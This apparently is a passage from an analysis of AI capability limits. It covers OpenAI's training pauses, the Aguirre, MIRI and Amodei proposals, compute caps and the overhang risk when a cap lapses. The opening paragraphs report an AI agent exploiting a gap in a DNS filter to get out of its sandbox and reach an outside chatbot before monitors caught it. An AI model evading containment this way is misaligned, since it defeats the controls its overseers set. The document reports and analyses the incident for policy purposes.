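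OpenAI has also shown that a leading company can stop a training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security improvements that followed were not enough. On 20 September, an agent looking for information found a gap in the filter on DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

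北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. In response, OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest generation of models and stopped running them with tools. It abandoned the affected training run for good and planned a new one with more safeguards, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

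The two pauses are evidence that a laboratory can stop despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that a capability limit would hold, because both followed accidents and OpenAI alone decided when to start again. By 22 November, Pachocki's chart of losses already included an unreleased model from that month. No laboratory has yet given up a model that worked well on the grounds that it was too capable.

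A limit has some support inside the companies. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Companies depend on these employees, who could make it harder to ignore a rule or hide a violation.

### Aguirre, MIRI and Amodei

Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to stop AI before it becomes superhuman and general. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, such as a system that is superhuman at designing medicines but can't pursue projects by itself.

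Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train AI and on the computation used to run it. The cap on running matters because a human-level system could still outperform people by working faster and in many copies. Governments would track how much computation each developer uses and require security features in the chips themselves, like those that lock a stolen phone. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He thinks that the technical means exist and that the main thing missing is political will.

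The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a stricter plan, a draft treaty, in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure McCandlish gave. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so small hidden clusters would pose little threat at first. But if the number of operations needed for the same result fell threefold each year, work that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years. This is a strong reason for the treaty's other main rule, a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence.

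Amodei wants to slow AI down without halting it. He hopes to gain a year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of ability. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models give researchers plenty to study. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the speed of progress, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that compliance can be verified.

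| Proposal | What it would limit | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation for training and running AI, and autonomous general systems at or above top human level | Each developer's use of computation, partly through security features in chips |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Where chips are, what they are running and whether banned research continues |
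| Amodei | The speed of progress | From inside each company, its safety practices, training processes and incidents |

Amodei's first step is the easiest, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to take it. It can show whether a company is keeping its promises, but it doesn't set a limit on capability, and an evaluator who finds a problem can only report it. MIRI's treaty would do the most to keep AI from passing human level, but it needs two rival governments, the United States and China, to accept inspections of some of their most valuable technology. They have made only a small start, with the United States announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents to China after a summit in September 2026.

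### When a limit lapses

If nobody adopts a limit, AI keeps advancing at its present speed and the effort of negotiating is wasted. A limit can also hold for a while and then collapse. By then, companies may have built up chips and algorithms they weren't allowed to use. Researchers call this stock an overhang, and it can produce a sudden jump in capability.

Suppose a cap freezes the effective compute of training runs for two years. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that, without the cap, computing hardware would grow 3.75-fold and algorithms would become three times as efficient each year. The size of the jump in effective compute when the cap ends depends on which of these trends continue under it.

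| What governments freeze for two years | What builds up meanwhile | Possible jump in effective compute when the freeze ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | Chips and algorithms | About 127-fold |
| Training runs and research | Chips | About 14-fold |
| Training runs and the stock of chips | Algorithms | 9-fold |
| All three | Nothing | None |

These figures are probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, and research would slow without large experiments. But they show why a cap on training alone is fragile. A 127-fold increase is about two years of normal growth, and if the cap failed, a company could use it all in a single training run of perhaps three months. AI would end up roughly as capable as it would have been without the cap, but people would have months instead of years to react.

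Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies move chips from research to other work, they can move them back. If they must wait before using a finished model, all its abilities become available at once when the wait ends. Unused algorithms can also leak to developers who never accepted the limit. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. By that test, a lapsed limit is better than none if people used the two years to learn how to monitor and control more capable systems, but may be worse if they only waited.

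A cap on AI capability ends more dangerously if one company breaks it secretly than if everyone expects it to end. Without a cap, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that secretly broke a two-year-old cap could gain a two-year lead over rivals that complied, in a single training run. The incentive to cheat therefore grows the longer the cap holds, unless the agreement also freezes progress in chips and research.

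Governments can avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in steps. If they let effective compute grow tenfold a year after the freeze, progress would resume at about its former speed and the world would keep the two years it had gained. This would require inspectors to keep counting chips and checking training runs long after the freeze ended.
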